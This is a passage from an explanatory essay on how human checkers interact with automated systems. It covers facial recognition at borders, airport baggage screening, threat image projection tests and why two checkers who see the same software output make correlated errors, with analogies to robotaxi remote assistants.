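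| What the checker sees | Correct when the software is right | Correct when the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The faces only | 84% | 84% |
| The faces and the software's answer | 93% | 69% |

If the software is right 95% of the time, the checker who sees its answers will be right about 92% of the time, which is better than the checker alone but worse than the software alone. Out of 100 results, the checker would correct three or four of the software's five errors and overturn about six of its 95 correct answers.

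*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments. People who saw the decisions of a system that was more than 90% accurate did better than people without help, but consistently worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that most people judge correctly without help, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

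Unlike the participants in these experiments, a border officer has the traveller present and can ask questions or inspect the passport. Still, the experiments all found an effect in the same direction. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) had earlier also found that wrong labels made people less accurate. Barragan and colleagues (2022) found that labels influenced people more when the faces were masked, which suggests that people rely more on the software when they have less information of their own.

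#### Which cases to send to a person

On these assumptions, a checker improves the result only when the software is right less than about 91% of the time. An airport could therefore let the software decide clear cases and have people check only those where its score is close to the threshold. If the software were right in about 70% of those cases, a checker would raise accuracy to 86%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because pairs that are hard for software are often hard for people too.

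An airport could also hide the software's answer until the checker has given their own. The checker would still be 84% accurate whether the software was right or wrong, and a disagreement between them would be a useful warning. This takes longer, and checkers may still guess that they are seeing a face because the software failed to match it. But it gives the airport two separate answers, which is the purpose of having a person check.

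### Baggage screeners and rare threats

A baggage screener also judges one image at a time, but almost every bag is harmless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

Rare failures have a similar effect on people who watch automation, but these volunteers had to answer for every picture, so they could not look away. They became quicker to answer "no" instead. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) later found that newly trained American airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare, so the effect is not confined to students with no stake in the result.

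Some of these errors seem easy to prevent. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people often realised they had missed something just after pressing the button, and that they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last response. An airport or robotaxi company could give checkers a short time to take back an answer. In Austin, even a retraction two seconds later might have stopped the car before it reached the bus.

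#### Who may dismiss an alarm

Modern scanners can detect explosives automatically, and the airport has to decide whether screeners may overrule an alarm. If they may, the scanner marks a suspicious area on the screen, and the screener can clear the bag after deciding that the area is harmless. Otherwise, every alarm automatically sends the bag for further inspection.

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested working screeners from two international airports, comparing results when they could clear the machine's alarms from the screen and when they could not. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs without help, and the automation improved only their detection of bare explosives, which are harder to recognise. Screeners with less than a year's experience got better at detecting both.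 People and machines together detected more when the screeners could not clear alarms from the screen, but the rate of false alarms was slightly higher, which the researchers considered acceptable.

A human check can lower detection. As an invented example, suppose a scanner raises an alarm for 90 of 100 explosives. Screeners wrongly clear one in five of those alarms, but find half of the ten explosives the scanner misses. Together they detect 77 (72 + 5). If screeners could not clear alarms, they would detect 95 (90 + 5), although staff would have to open more harmless bags.

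In both arrangements a person examines the bags that the scanner passes and can stop any of them, but can no longer overrule an alarm. The same principle would suit the school bus case, where an assistant could always tell a car to stop but could not release it from a suspected stop signal with one word. It suits a passport gate less well, because a person who cannot overrule a false rejection cannot help the passenger.

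#### Test images

Airports measure how well their baggage screeners perform with a method that robotaxi companies could copy. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener does not know in advance which bags contain one of these pictures. After the screener responds, the software reveals the test.

Real bombs are so rare that an airport could never estimate a screener's miss rate from them. Suppose a screener sees 600 bags a shift and 1 in 100 contains a projected threat, which gives 1,200 tests over 200 shifts. If the screener detects 80% of them, the airport can estimate the true detection rate to within about 2 percentage points. After a month, with about 100 tests, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so a manager should not punish someone for one bad month.

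The tests may also improve performance, because they make threats less rare and give immediate feedback. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that several remedies failed, but a short burst of practice helped. During the practice, targets were common and people learned whether they were right. For a time afterwards, they detected rare targets well without feedback. This was a laboratory result, and a projected threat in 1 bag of 100 is still rare, so the benefit at a checkpoint is likely to be smaller.

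Projected images test only whether the screener recognises a threat on the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those failures may have happened during body searches, which projected images don't test. The images also need to match the way the scanner now works. If its detector marks real explosives but not projected ones, the results will measure how well screeners perform without help, not how often they wrongly dismiss an alarm.

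A robotaxi company could test its assistants in the same way by hiding recorded requests in their live queue, including some that show partly obscured buses with their signals on. It would have to pause the tests when real cars were waiting.

### Why two checkers may not be two checks

The AI Act requires two people to confirm some remote face matches, but the second person adds less protection if both have seen the software's result.

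Suppose ceiling cameras at an airport wrongly match a passenger with someone on a banned list. Without seeing the software's answer, each of the two checkers from the earlier calculation has a 16% chance of wrongly confirming the match. If their errors are independent, both will confirm it about 2.5% of the time.

If both of them see the word "match", the chance that each wrongly confirms rises to 31%, and the chance that both do rises to about 9.5%, nearly four times as high. This holds even if they sit in separate rooms and never speak to each other, because the software's output makes both more likely to make the same mistake.

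The shared picture makes things worse. Suppose that one in five of the software's false matches involves a close lookalike, which each checker accepts 90% of the time, and that each accepts 16% of the rest. Each checker still accepts about 31% overall. But both now accept the false match about 18% of the time:

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.18.

An airport that measured each checker separately and multiplied the results would expect 9.5%. To find the real figure, it would have to record how often both checkers were wrong about the same face.

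Hiding the software's answer and the first checker's answer from the second checker removes part of the problem, but more people who are on the list would walk past undetected. Two checkers who see only the faces would both confirm a true match about 71% of the time, compared with 87% if they both saw the software's answer. That may be an acceptable trade-off when a false match leads to detention, and a poor one when the list contains terrorism suspects.

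A second checker helps more by examining different evidence than by giving another opinion on the same evidence. For example, one checker could compare the camera image with the photograph on the list while a colleague examines the passenger's passport. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) found a related advantage in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, where combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining the judgements of two examiners. The examiner and the algorithm judged the faces separately before the researchers combined their scores, so neither could influence the other.

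A second assistant might have stopped the Waymo car in Austin, but if a passing vehicle had hidden the stop arms, both assistants could have watched the same few seconds of video and answered "No". It would have been better to show the second assistant a later view, after the traffic had cleared, and to keep the car where it was until they answered.
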